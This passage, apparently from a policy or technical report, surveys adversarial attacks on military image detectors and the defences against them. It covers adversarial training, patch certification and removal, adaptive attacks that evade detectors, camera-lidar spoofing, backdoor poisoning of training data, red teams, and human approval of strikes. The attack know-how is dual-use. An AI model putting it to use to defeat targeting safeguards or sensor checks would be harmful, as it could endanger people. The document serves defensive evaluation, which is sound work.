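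Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised the whole field in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found none. In the field's favourite example, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works in any light. Gilmer and colleagues also distinguish attackers who must preserve the content of an input from those who can build one from scratch. A crew that paints stripes on a truck belongs to the first group, because the truck still has to carry supplies, while soldiers who inflate a dummy belong to the second.

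The researchers also attacked a model for reading handwritten digits that was then the best at resisting small pixel changes. When they altered only the background and left the digit legible, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the model.

An opponent may be able to fool a model without altering anything, by trying ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. The adversary in the earlier example, who learned which vehicles a detector missed and copied their tarpaulins, began the same way. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary pictures. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five researchers, disagreed in part. He thought it mattered more how easily an attacker can find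 and repeat an error, so a defence might be worth some extra random mistakes if it removes the easily exploited ones.

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of military systems in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO. They consider it unrealistic for an opponent to add noise inside a well-protected camera system, but think an opponent could attach a printed patch to a tank.

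### Training on adversarial inputs

Adversarial training uses attacked pictures as training examples. For each picture, an inner search looks for the allowed change that most increases the model's loss $L$:

$$\tilde{x}^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{B}\Big[\tilde{x}^{(t)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big]$$

The sign of the gradient determines whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. If a step takes a pixel past the limit, the operator $\Pi_B$ moves it back to the limit. With steps of 2 and a limit of 8, a pixel that starts at 100 and keeps getting brighter reaches 108 after four steps and stays there.

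The outer update then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered picture. Over many pictures, the two steps aim at

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),y)\Big]$$

The training target is the worst-case error defined earlier. A ten-step search multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly eleven. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, though researchers often use larger models to make up for lost accuracy.

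The work closest to military use is *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which trained three networks this way to recognise vehicles and ships in radar images. For everyday photographs, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) set up a public leaderboard of robust models, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of the leaderboard's entries with ordinary models. The table gives some of the best results.

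| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tiny photographs in 10 classes | 8 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, tiny photographs in 100 classes | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, larger photographs in 1,000 classes | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| MSTAR, radar images of vehicles | 8 | 94.8% | 83.8% |
| FUSAR-Ship, radar images of ships | 8 | 54.5% | 42.4% |

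Wickramasinghe and colleagues attacked their models with only one method, a longer version of the search used in training, whereas the leaderboard uses four. Their most impressive-looking result is on MSTAR, where all pictures of a vehicle type show the same ground. On the ship dataset, with only 500 training images, the best network was right barely half the time even without an attack.

Their main contribution is making such models small enough for satellites and other platforms with little computing power. They shrank one network from 228 to 12.5 megabytes, and its accuracy under attack on MSTAR fell only from 75.4 to 73.1 percent. On a programmable chip, it classified an image in about 0.2 milliseconds, so speed is no obstacle to using adversarial training in a weapon. A bigger problem is that the tests cover faint changes to pixels, not the bright echoes of the metal reflectors described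 earlier.

Robustness also costs ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that robust models were right 8.5 percentage points less often, on average, than ordinary models with the same architecture. Whether this is worth paying depends on how often the adversary attacks. Let $c$ be the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, $g$ the gain on attacked ones and $p$ the share of pictures that the adversary attacks. The robust model makes fewer errors overall if

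$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The robust ImageNet models got an average of 46.7 percent of attacked pictures right. If an ordinary model gets them all wrong, the break-even share is 8.5/(8.5 + 46.7), or about 15 percent. A drone over a defended position might well encounter deception at that rate. But the calculation counts only attacks of the kind used in training. If the adversary uses tarpaulins instead, $g$ may be close to zero, and the deployer would lose accuracy on unattacked pictures for almost no gain.

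Adversarial training could even make a deployed system less accurate in fog. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 small photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74 percent right, while the three adversarially trained models got between 22 and 39 percent. The adversarially trained models date from 2019 and 2020, and Croce and colleagues note that such training helps on average across many kinds of corruption. But smoke and fog are common on battlefields, so a buyer should test for them separately.

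### Cars seen from above

Training a detector this way is harder than training a classifier, especially with few pictures. A camera at a new site has its own height, angle and light, so the deployer may have only a few hundred suitable labelled images. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the radar work of the same name, describes a method for this situation. In its scenario, the adversary puts one printed patch on the roof of a car, and the defender has fewer than 1,000 training pictures.

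Wang and colleagues put patches of random pixels on the cars during training instead of searching for the worst patch. They also black out everything outside the boxes around the cars, so that the detector learns from the cars and not from the street. Blacking out the background could teach the detector that anything not black is a car, so the last phase of training adds the original pictures back in. In use, the detector receives ordinary pictures, and the method adds no delay.

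The detector's confidence in cars without patches stayed above 0.90. Under attack, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences. The tests included printed patches and attackers who knew about the defence and optimised their patches against it. The result is encouraging, but it is hard to tell from a gain in confidence how many more cars the detector would find. With a detection threshold of 0.5, a rise from 0.30 to 0.62 would mean that a missed car is detected, but an equal rise from 0.10 to 0.42 would not. The main tests also used a fixed camera above a street, which has a much steadier view than a drone in its final dive.

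### Covering parts of the picture

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the answer. Most proofs for patches rest on the fact that a patch does nothing if the software covers it. PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, works roughly as follows for a classifier:

1. The deployer assumes that there is one patch, no larger than a given size.
2. The software makes many copies of the picture and blanks out a different region in each, so that at least one blank covers the whole patch wherever it is.
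3. The classifier labels every copy. If all the labels agree, the software accepts that label.
4. If some labels differ from the majority, the software adds a second blank to each of those copies, trying every position. It accepts a minority label only if the label survives every second blank.

Suppose the classifier recognises a truck with any two regions of the image missing. A patch that changes the label to "bush" can't succeed under these rules, because one of the second blanks always covers the patch and restores the label "truck". The proof holds for any pattern in the patch, so studying the defence doesn't help the adversary.

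With 36 blanks, the classifier runs 36 times per picture when all the labels agree. At 10 milliseconds a run, that takes 0.36 seconds, during which a camera delivers about eleven new frames. To show that a test picture meets the condition, the deployer must also check all 630 pairs of blanks. This check needs a clean picture and its correct label, and a drone in flight has neither. The certificate therefore applies only to performance on test pictures, not to the frames the drone captures in flight. *MRCert* (2026) works on certifying pictures that already contain a patch, and *CertMask* (2025) works on better ways of placing the blanks.

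ObjectSeeker extends the idea to detectors. It draws lines across the picture, blanks out each side of every line in turn, and has the detector search what is left. If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, blanking out that side removes it. With 30 lines in each direction, the detector has to search 120 partial pictures as well as the whole one.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared ObjectSeeker with defences that offer no proof, using images of people with a printed pattern pasted on to them. One strong attack cut YOLOv3's average precision to 32 out of 100. ObjectSeeker raised it to 69, and the best unproven defence raised it to 87. The comparison is slightly unfair to ObjectSeeker because the attack wasn't designed to beat any of the defences. An unproven defence's score can fall when the adversary adapts, whereas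 a certificate holds as long as the patch stays within the limits. But the adversary decides the number and size of the patches, and Zheng and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker's computing needs rise exponentially with the number.

### Finding and removing patches

Most of the unproven methods in that comparison are meant to find the patch and erase it before the picture reaches the detector. Some look for a typical property of patches, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Others train a second model on examples of patches, or use a generative model to find areas that look unlike ordinary pictures.

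Zheng and colleagues tested nine such defences with 94 patches and 11 detectors. The table gives each defence's lowest score, which is for the detector and type of attack it handled worst.

| Defence | What it looks for | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31 | not given |
| NutNet | Areas unlike ordinary pictures | 77 | 56 |
| PAD | Areas that do not fit their surroundings | 76 | 41 |
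| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training data | 76 | 47 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 72 | 30 |
| SAC | The outline of known kinds of patch | 61 | 21 |

NutNet took 71 milliseconds per picture, or about 14 pictures a second. PAD took around 30 seconds per picture, long enough for a drone flying at 100 km/h to cover more than 800 m. PAD also did worse with printed patches photographed by a phone, because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them.

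Patches that look like natural objects were harder to remove. One of them, DM-NAP, lowered the average score to 71, and NAPGuard raised it only to 74. Against a more garish attack, NAPGuard raised the score from 37 to 79. The natural-looking patches did less damage before any defense was applied, so an adversary who uses them gives up strength to be harder to find.

The defences depend heavily on the pictures used to develop them. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on a wider range of patches, then tested them on two types of patch they had not been trained on. SAC's score against one of these types rose from 4 to 71, but another defence's rose only from 18 to 22. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that PAD and NAPGuard worked well on a standard set of pedestrian pictures, but that on high-resolution pictures PAD often failed to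 find the patch and NAPGuard's detection score fell by half.

The same difficulty arises with military images. Liezenga and colleagues assembled a small set of photographs of military and civilian vehicles and used it to test existing methods of finding patches. Most did poorly, and a simple model of their own did better. They wanted to find corrupted training data, but protecting a drone in flight also requires software that can find a patch on a tank. They concluded that the field first needs large, representative military data sets.

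### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. Suppose a defence gives each pattern $T$ a suspicion score $q(T)$ and removes anything that scores too high. The adversary can include that score in the search for a pattern:

$$T^{*}=\arg\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\big[s(T)+\lambda\,q(T)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score for the vehicle, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding suspicion. The defence still works only if the patterns that hide a vehicle well also look suspicious.

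Many defences have failed this test. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye had shown that 18 defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke another 13, most of which had withstood adaptive attacks by their own inventors. Those inventors had not tried hard enough to break their defences, an easy mistake to make because a successful attack would have shown that their own work had failed.

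Standard attacks have since made it harder to exaggerate robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts how Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with one fixed set of attacks and found that many of the original papers had overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points. The standard figures can still fall, because the RobustBench leaderboard accepts lower scores when someone finds a better attack. This may explain why Bunzel gives 75.3 percent for one of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, while a list from RobustBench gives the same model 73.1 percent.

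Gilmer and colleagues suggest a way to check such results. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, since they can always ignore the extra knowledge. If a defence appears to resist a fully informed attacker better than an uninformed one, the informed attack was probably too weak.

In the 2025 comparison, Zheng and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks, which substantially bypassed many of the defences. SAC was easy to beat. LGS looks for abrupt changes, so the researchers beat it by making their patches smoother. PAD held up well, which they attribute to its complexity, because this makes it difficult to calculate a useful gradient through it. They draw the same conclusion about a defence that relies on randomness.

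These are weak grounds for trusting PAD. Croce and colleagues keep defences with random steps or unusable gradients off their leaderboard because such features often only hide errors that a better search may later find. The explanation for two other defences, Jedi and Zmask, is more reassuring. They look for properties that a patch needs to work, such as very strong activity inside the detector. Suppressing those properties to evade the defence also makes the patch less effective.

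An adaptive attack in a laboratory is harsher than most attacks in war, because the attacker usually has a copy of the defence and can test thousands of patterns against it. An adversary at the front may not know which defence a drone carries until it captures one.

### What GARD produced

The US military's main research effort on this problem was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme of the defence research agency DARPA. It aimed to find defences that work against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* lists four public products:

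- Armory, a platform for testing defences repeatedly under the same conditions
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences
- APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches in real places
- teaching material from Google with deliberately simple defences to practise on

According to DARPA (2021), the toolbox existed before the programme, which worked to develop it further. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. DARPA requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

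Most of the public products help people test defences, which is valuable because many untested ones have failed. They don't include a detector that is safe to deploy. Some of the tests were also very different from battlefield conditions. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes how researchers in GARD's seventh evaluation digitally inserted patches into simulated street scenes. The patches were not part of the simulated world, so its weather and nearby objects did not affect their appearance as they would outdoors.

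DARPA's next programme, *SABER*, responds to how little such tests reveal about weapons in use. *SABER* states that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown" because nobody has practically demonstrated the published attacks in operational settings. The programme is building a team to attack ground and air systems that the US military could deploy within one to three years. If the team publishes even its overall success rates, they will be more useful to a deployer than another ranking of models tested on small photographs.

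### Patterns and decoys outside the tests

Covering or erasing an adversarial pattern does not work as a defence when the pattern spans the whole vehicle. If a truck is 60 pixels long and the software blanks out a 15-pixel patch on the bonnet, most of the truck remains visible. If the pattern covers the truck from end to end, blanking out the pattern also hides the truck, so no certificate is possible.

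Erasing suspicious areas could help the adversary. A crew might paint a truck to look like a giant adversarial patch, and the defence would then delete it from the image. Nobody seems to have tested this on vehicles, but PAD tends to erase people, which shows how it could happen. A safer design would re-examine a large suspicious area instead of erasing it.

Adversarial training can cover such patterns in principle. Its inner search would optimise paint on a simulated vehicle instead of changing pixels directly, much as the adversary's search does. The model would then resist patterns like those in its training, but Gilmer and colleagues note that such gains tend not to carry over to other kinds of attack. Real paint also loses much of its effect outdoors, so the main result of this training might be lower accuracy on ordinary images.

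None of the three approaches restores information that a net or a tarpaulin has hidden. Plain stripes and tarpaulins are also designed without an optimisation search, so they contain no optimised pattern for the software to detect. The obvious remedy is ordinary retraining on pictures of them.

Reported results are better for patches that create false targets. The patches in APRICOT are meant to make a detector report objects that are not there, and *PAD* (2024) reports that its method cut their success rate to 2.27 percent. To a person, these patches don't look like the objects they imitate, so they stand out from their surroundings. An inflatable tank does look like a tank, so erasing suspicious areas offers little protection against it.

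ObjectSeeker may make decoys slightly more effective because it collects the objects found in any of its partial pictures, which gives a dummy many chances to pass as a target. That trade-off is reasonable for a system that must not miss a pedestrian, but poor for a weapon that must not fire at the wrong thing. The training that Wang and colleagues use could have a similar drawback. Missing vehicle tracks are one of the few clues that a tank is fake, and blacking out the background removes that clue from many of the training pictures.

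All these methods protect image classification. They don't help when a drone has accepted a false satellite position, or when it has correctly recognised civilians beside its target.

### Larger and multimodal models

Larger models resist small pixel changes better, but robustness improves slowly with size. In one pair of entries on the RobustBench list, the larger network has about seven times as many parameters as the smaller one and correctly classifies 70.7 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 67.3 percent. Robust models have also closed some of the gap with ordinary models in accuracy on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, their average rose from 63 percent in 2019 to 77 percent in 2024, while the best ordinary model went from 88 to 91 percent. When Bunzel made the comparison in July 2026, the newest robust model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so these figures leave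 out two years of rapid progress in AI.

Newer detectors also seem to withstand patches better, though not always. Without any defence, scores in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues rise steadily from 22 for YOLOv2 to 65 for YOLOv7, but DDETR, which has a more modern transformer design than most of the others, scored only 5. Each detector therefore needs its own test.

The evidence is thinner for multimodal models, which handle pictures and text together. Their wider knowledge could help them identify decoys, for example by detecting that a 40-tonne tank has left no tracks in soft ground, if the camera records the ground clearly. But they are also vulnerable to written signs, as described earlier. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues includes no multimodal model. SABER will not fill this gap either, because DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness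 (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes large language models and other foundation models from its scenarios.

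## Defending the whole system: several sensors, retraining, testing and human checks

A deployer can also design the rest of the system to catch the detector's errors, for example with a second sensor or a person who confirms each strike. These safeguards help most when they don't fail for the same reasons as the detector. A careful adversary will therefore look for a deception that defeats the detector and the safeguards at once.

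### Two sensors and one decoy

Suppose a drone has an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, each with its own detector. Each detector mistakes 20 percent of decoys for tanks and misses 10 percent of real tanks. If the drone attacks only when both detectors report a tank, and their errors are independent, it attacks 4 percent of decoys (0.2 × 0.2). But it also attacks only 81 percent of real tanks (0.9 × 0.9), so it misses 19 percent of them instead of 10 percent. The table compares this rule with some others.

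| The drone attacks if | Decoys accepted | Real tanks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor reports a tank | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two sensors do | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two sensors does | 36% | 1% |
| At least two of three sensors do | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Voting among three sensors works better than a single sensor on both counts, but it requires two more sensors on a drone that may be very cheap.

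These figures depend on the errors being independent. If each sensor accepts a decoy with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If a decoy has a 20 percent chance of fooling each of two sensors ($p = 0.2$), its chance of fooling both is 4 percent when the correlation $\rho$ is 0, 12 percent when it is 0.5 and 20 percent when it is 1. A plain inflatable tank might fool the camera but rarely the thermal sensor. A tank with a realistic heater fools both or neither much more often, which raises $\rho$.

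In a field with 10 tanks and 40 decoys, a drone with one camera accepts 9 tanks and 8 decoys as real on average. If two sensors must agree and their errors are independent, it accepts about 8 tanks and 1.6 decoys, so 84 percent of its strikes are aimed at tanks. If any decoy that fools one sensor also fools the other, it accepts about 8 tanks and 8 decoys. The second sensor then makes the drone slightly worse, because the drone misses about one more tank and rejects no more decoys. Software that still treated the errors as independent would calculate an 84 percent chance that an accepted object is real, when the chance is only 50 percent.

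Requiring agreement also makes hiding easier, because a crew has to defeat only one of the sensors. A cover that hides a tank from the thermal sensor 90 percent of the time raises the drone's miss rate from 19 to 91 percent. If either sensor alone could trigger an attack, the same cover would raise the miss rate only from 1 to 9 percent, but a decoy would then have to fool only one sensor.

When sensors disagree, looking again is often more useful than taking a majority vote. If the camera shows a tank but the thermal sensor detects nothing warm, the object may be an inflatable decoy or a real tank that has cooled overnight. A second pass or a radar image might show which it is, if the drone has time.

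### Attacks on cameras and lidar together

Most public research on deceiving combined sensors concerns self-driving cars with cameras and lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The results also matter for military vehicles. DARPA says its RACER off-road vehicle carries both kinds of sensor.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, first tried existing attacks that insert false lidar points to create an object. These attacks failed against systems that also used a camera, which is good evidence that a second sensor helps. Because a camera shows a car's direction well but its distance poorly, the researchers then placed false lidar points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. The camera and lidar data still appeared consistent, and all eight perception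 programs tested were significantly vulnerable.

A single object can also deceive both sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched for changes to an obstacle's shape that would make a car's software miss it. Shape affects both the lidar points and the camera picture, so one altered object could fool both. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time across several types of object. In simulation, a car running an industrial driving system hit the obstacle every time. The researchers also printed such objects and recorded them with real sensors, but the collisions happened only in the simulator.

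An attacker can sometimes defeat a system with several sensors by deceiving only one of them. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2024) attacked only the camera in six systems that combined it with lidar, and compromised all six. In one result, average precision fell from 82 to 35 out of 100, although the lidar data were genuine. These systems mix camera and lidar data inside a neural network, where corrupted camera data can outweigh sound lidar data, whereas a simple vote keeps the two sensors' answers separate until the end. A deployer who buys a drone with two sensors therefore needs to know how the software combines their data, and should test it with each sensor deceived in turn.

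### Retraining on pictures from the front

When a new disguise appears, the deployer can collect pictures of it, label them and continue training the detector on a mix of new and old pictures. As noted earlier, RAND estimated that a fix would take days to weeks to develop and hours to distribute, plus however long it takes someone to notice the problem.

If the whole process takes $L$ days and the adversary keeps each disguise for $T$ days, the disguise works about $L/T$ of the time. With a two-week process and a new paint scheme every 60 days, that is 23 percent. If the adversary repaints every two weeks, the detector is always out of date. But the adversary has to repaint every truck, while the deployer trains one detector and copies it to every drone. The deployer can therefore win without retraining very quickly, as long as repainting costs the adversary more than it gains. The deployer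 should also keep old disguises in the training data, or the adversary can reuse them.

How quickly a detector can be retrained depends partly on who holds the footage. In Ukraine, drone crews record much of it. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 crews, had collected 2 million hours since 2022. A company that trains detectors may have no such archive, and a foreign supplier may have to wait for an army to share its footage. In the United States, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered defence and intelligence agencies to start joint exchanges of AI data and models within 120 days. It also requires them to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement protects against harmful updates, but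 it may also delay useful ones.

Retraining a detector can also make it worse at other tasks. In a civilian example, Waymo's August 2025 update introduced a fault that led its cars to drive past school buses. Each new version needs testing on the old tasks as well as the new disguise, and that testing adds to $L$.

### Misleading examples in the training data

Because the adversary influences what the drones film, it can exploit retraining. Liezenga and colleagues studied the most worrying form of data poisoning, the backdoor. An attacker adds a visual trigger, such as a printed patch, to some of the training pictures, and the detector learns to link the trigger with a label of the attacker's choice. The detector behaves normally until someone fixes the same patch to a real tank, so testing might not reveal the backdoor.

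Liezenga and colleagues' attack on a detector of military vehicles worked only when they had poisoned a substantial share of the data, so they question how practical it is. They also assumed an attacker who could change the labels. An adversary at the front can only put things in front of the camera and hope the detector learns a false association from pictures that the deployer's annotators have labeled correctly. They describe attacks that leave labels alone as more realistic but harder, because the changes must stay hidden from people and still work.

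Small, frequent updates are easier to poison than a large original collection because an attacker needs fewer pictures to make up the same share. If an attack needed 10 percent of the pictures, an adversary would have to get 10,000 into a collection of 100,000, but only 200 into a batch of 2,000 from the past week. Mixing each batch with older pictures lowers the poisoned share, and recording where every picture came from lets the deployer remove a suspicious group later.

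Software can also screen the pictures. Liezenga and colleagues trained a network to compress and rebuild slices of ordinary images. It rebuilds unfamiliar patches badly, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt slices is a warning. They chose to flag such pictures rather than erase them automatically, because the deployer can also learn from a poisoned picture what the adversary is attempting. This screening would not catch a good inflatable tank, because it looks like an ordinary tank.

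### Why a fixed test is not enough

Suppose the deployer tests the updated detector against ten known disguises before sending it to the front. It misses 5 percent of vehicles under nine of them and 60 percent under the tenth. The average miss rate is 10.5 percent, which would pass a limit of 15 percent. But an adversary who discovers which disguise works will put it on every vehicle, and the detector will then miss 60 percent. The worst of the ten results is therefore more informative than the average, though it still doesn't account for new disguises the adversary invents after the drones arrive.

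As with the trial flights discussed earlier, a larger test does not help if it leaves out the new disguise. Reusing the test also makes it easier to pass, because developers who retrain the detector each time it fails gradually fit it to those ten disguises. The detector's score then rises faster than its resistance to new disguises.

A better test includes an opponent who can react. In a red-team exercise, a group on the deployer's own side plays the adversary, studies the system and keeps trying to deceive it. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed one proves much less because the result depends on the team's skill, time, money and knowledge of the system. The useful results are how much effort the first success took, how well the same trick worked on later attempts, and how long the developers took to repair the fault before the team deceived the system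 again.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, already requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes those caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys. An attack by a drone on an inflatable tank can therefore count as a failure under the directive even if the drone's detector worked as its developers intended.

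Several other requirements bear on deception:

- Systems that use AI must be resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing.
- Testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram such systems on new input data.
- After a weapon enters service, the armed forces must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing.
- A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must break it off or ask an operator.

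The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no time limit for reprogramming. It also leaves testers to decide which countermeasures are realistic. A tester who considers only decoys the enemy already owns could satisfy the wording but learn little about how the system would handle future ones.

Fully autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if the expected countermeasures differ enough that the earlier approval doesn't cover them. This is a sensible check on old assumptions, but it may delay an update needed to deal with a new disguise. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

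Many of the systems in earlier sections would not need this review. A drone whose operator picks the target and whose software only steers the final approach counts as semi-autonomous, so it needs ordinary testing but no senior approval. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms at all, even if a scout drone's software mistakes a decoy for a rocket launcher and passes the location to an armed drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would help close this gap.

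All the requirements described here come from the January 2023 version of the text, which may have changed since. According to CSIS, President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026, to be completed within 90 days and followed by yearly reviews, to keep pace with AI's rapidly changing capabilities. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* confirms that the previous update was in January 2023, so there was no revision in 2025. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline for the new update as early September. It was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions.

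### SABER and other red teams

The directive's demand for tests against adaptive adversaries is hard to meet because methods for such tests barely exist. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages DARPA's SABER programme, says there is no well-developed way to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems already in use for weaknesses that such adversaries could exploit. He is particularly concerned about how an adversary might combine several kinds of attack.

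SABER is meant to build a model red team that could do this. Its test systems include RACER and an aircraft with ordinary and thermal cameras. When a bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, DARPA replied that the red team would have to consider effects on several. DARPA will also give the attackers different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much a captured drone or a leaked manual would help an adversary. AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, reports that the programme should last about two years, in four stages, with three quarters of that time spent building the team and its tools and carrying out assessments.

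DARPA's public material describes SABER's aims and rules but gives no success rates, so RAND's flights over a patched Jeep are still among the few published field trials of this kind.

In January 2025 the Pentagon's AI office reported some results from a different sort of red team, in which more than 200 medical staff and analysts tested language models for military medicine and found over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The exercise shows that outsiders can find many faults in a short time, but it involved chatbots and no enemy. The June 2026 memorandum could lead to more relevant work, since the White House also asked for standard testing methods and, if money is available, a test range for national security AI. Officials are to publish those methods only "where appropriate". Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of successful attacks would help an adversary, but a failure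 rate published without the method would reveal much less.

### What a person can see

A person who confirms each strike acts like one more sensor and, like any added sensor, helps less if they make the same mistakes as the rest of the system. If the software accepts half of all decoys and the person independently accepts half of those, a quarter get through. But the decoys that pass the software are likely to be the better ones, and the person may be looking at the same blurred video. If the person accepts 80 percent of those decoys, 40 percent of the total get through.

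| Deception | What the person sees | Likely to notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes on a truck | A striped truck | Yes, if anyone looks |
| A good inflatable tank | A tank | Not from the video alone |
| A faint pattern that makes software label a bus as a tank | A bus in the video, or a tank symbol on a map | Yes from the video, no from the symbol |
| A false satellite position | A believable place on the map | Only if the landscape looks wrong |

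Whether an operator can catch the error caused by the faint pattern depends on what the screen shows. An operator watching the video won't notice the pattern but can see that the vehicle is a bus. An operator who gets only a symbol and a confidence score can only repeat the software's judgement. Better video may not help much against decoys and false positions, so the operator needs independent information, such as yesterday's pictures of the same field or a position worked out from the terrain.

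A person who reviews only what the software flags can correct its false positives but not its misses, so if the software misses a striped truck, the reviewer will too.

### Humans as a fail-safe

*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) argues on precautionary grounds for a high standard of human control over targeting decisions. Small changes to a picture have led software to mistake a school bus for an ostrich, an error no human operator would make. The weakness is inherent in current learning methods, so developers cannot simply repair it, and a weapon that was predictable in testing may suddenly become unpredictable when someone attacks it. Since people do not share this weakness, a person who must approve the target can catch errors that the software can't.

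The argument is strongest for absurd mistakes and weaker for ordinary decoys, which fool people and software for the same reasons. Amoroso and colleagues also overstate the threat somewhat when they write that such attacks are being "systematically carried out" on systems in the real world. Their example is an experiment in which scientists used a projector to make a stop sign register as a speed limit. Most later attempts to fool commercial cars with altered signs failed.

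An adversary can also attack the human check. To approve a target sensibly, an operator may need to know why the software chose it. In one experiment, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The software still labelled it correctly, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind the truck. A false explanation could make an operator reject a real target or approve a false one.

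A human check also takes time. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre and only 11 to cover the last 300 m. A person can judge a clear picture in that time but can't call for another drone to take a second look.

Workload makes this worse. If ten drones each report one possible target a minute, and a careful look takes 15 seconds, there are 150 seconds of work in every minute. A single operator would have to cut each look to 6 seconds or let most of the reports wait. An adversary who puts out enough decoys to double the number of reports halves that time again, even if the operator rejects every decoy. Tired people with only seconds to decide tend to accept the system's output. Human involvement did not prevent two of the failures described earlier. An American crew fired the Patriot missile that killed two British airmen, and a remote assistant told a Waymo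 car that the school bus in front of it did not have active signals.

The third problem is that human approval depends on a radio link, which the adversary can jam. If the drone must have approval, it has to abandon the attack when the link is jammed, so a jammer protects every target around it. If the drone may attack anyway, the adversary can remove the safeguard by jamming the link. Systems such as VGI-9 partly avoid this choice because the pilot confirms the target before the drone reaches the jammed zone. That check covers the choice of truck, but something can still pull the tracker onto another object afterwards.

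US policy has never required a person to approve each target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the original directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor contained the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might exercise by choosing the area and the type of target in advance.

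### The case for bounded weapons

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) defends that approach. The legal principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military targets. Wood argues that the principle regulates how people use weapons, not which weapons they own, so a machine's inability to recognise every civilian does not make the machine unlawful everywhere. In wars between regular armies, much of the fighting is against equipment, and recognising a tank or a jet is fairly simple.

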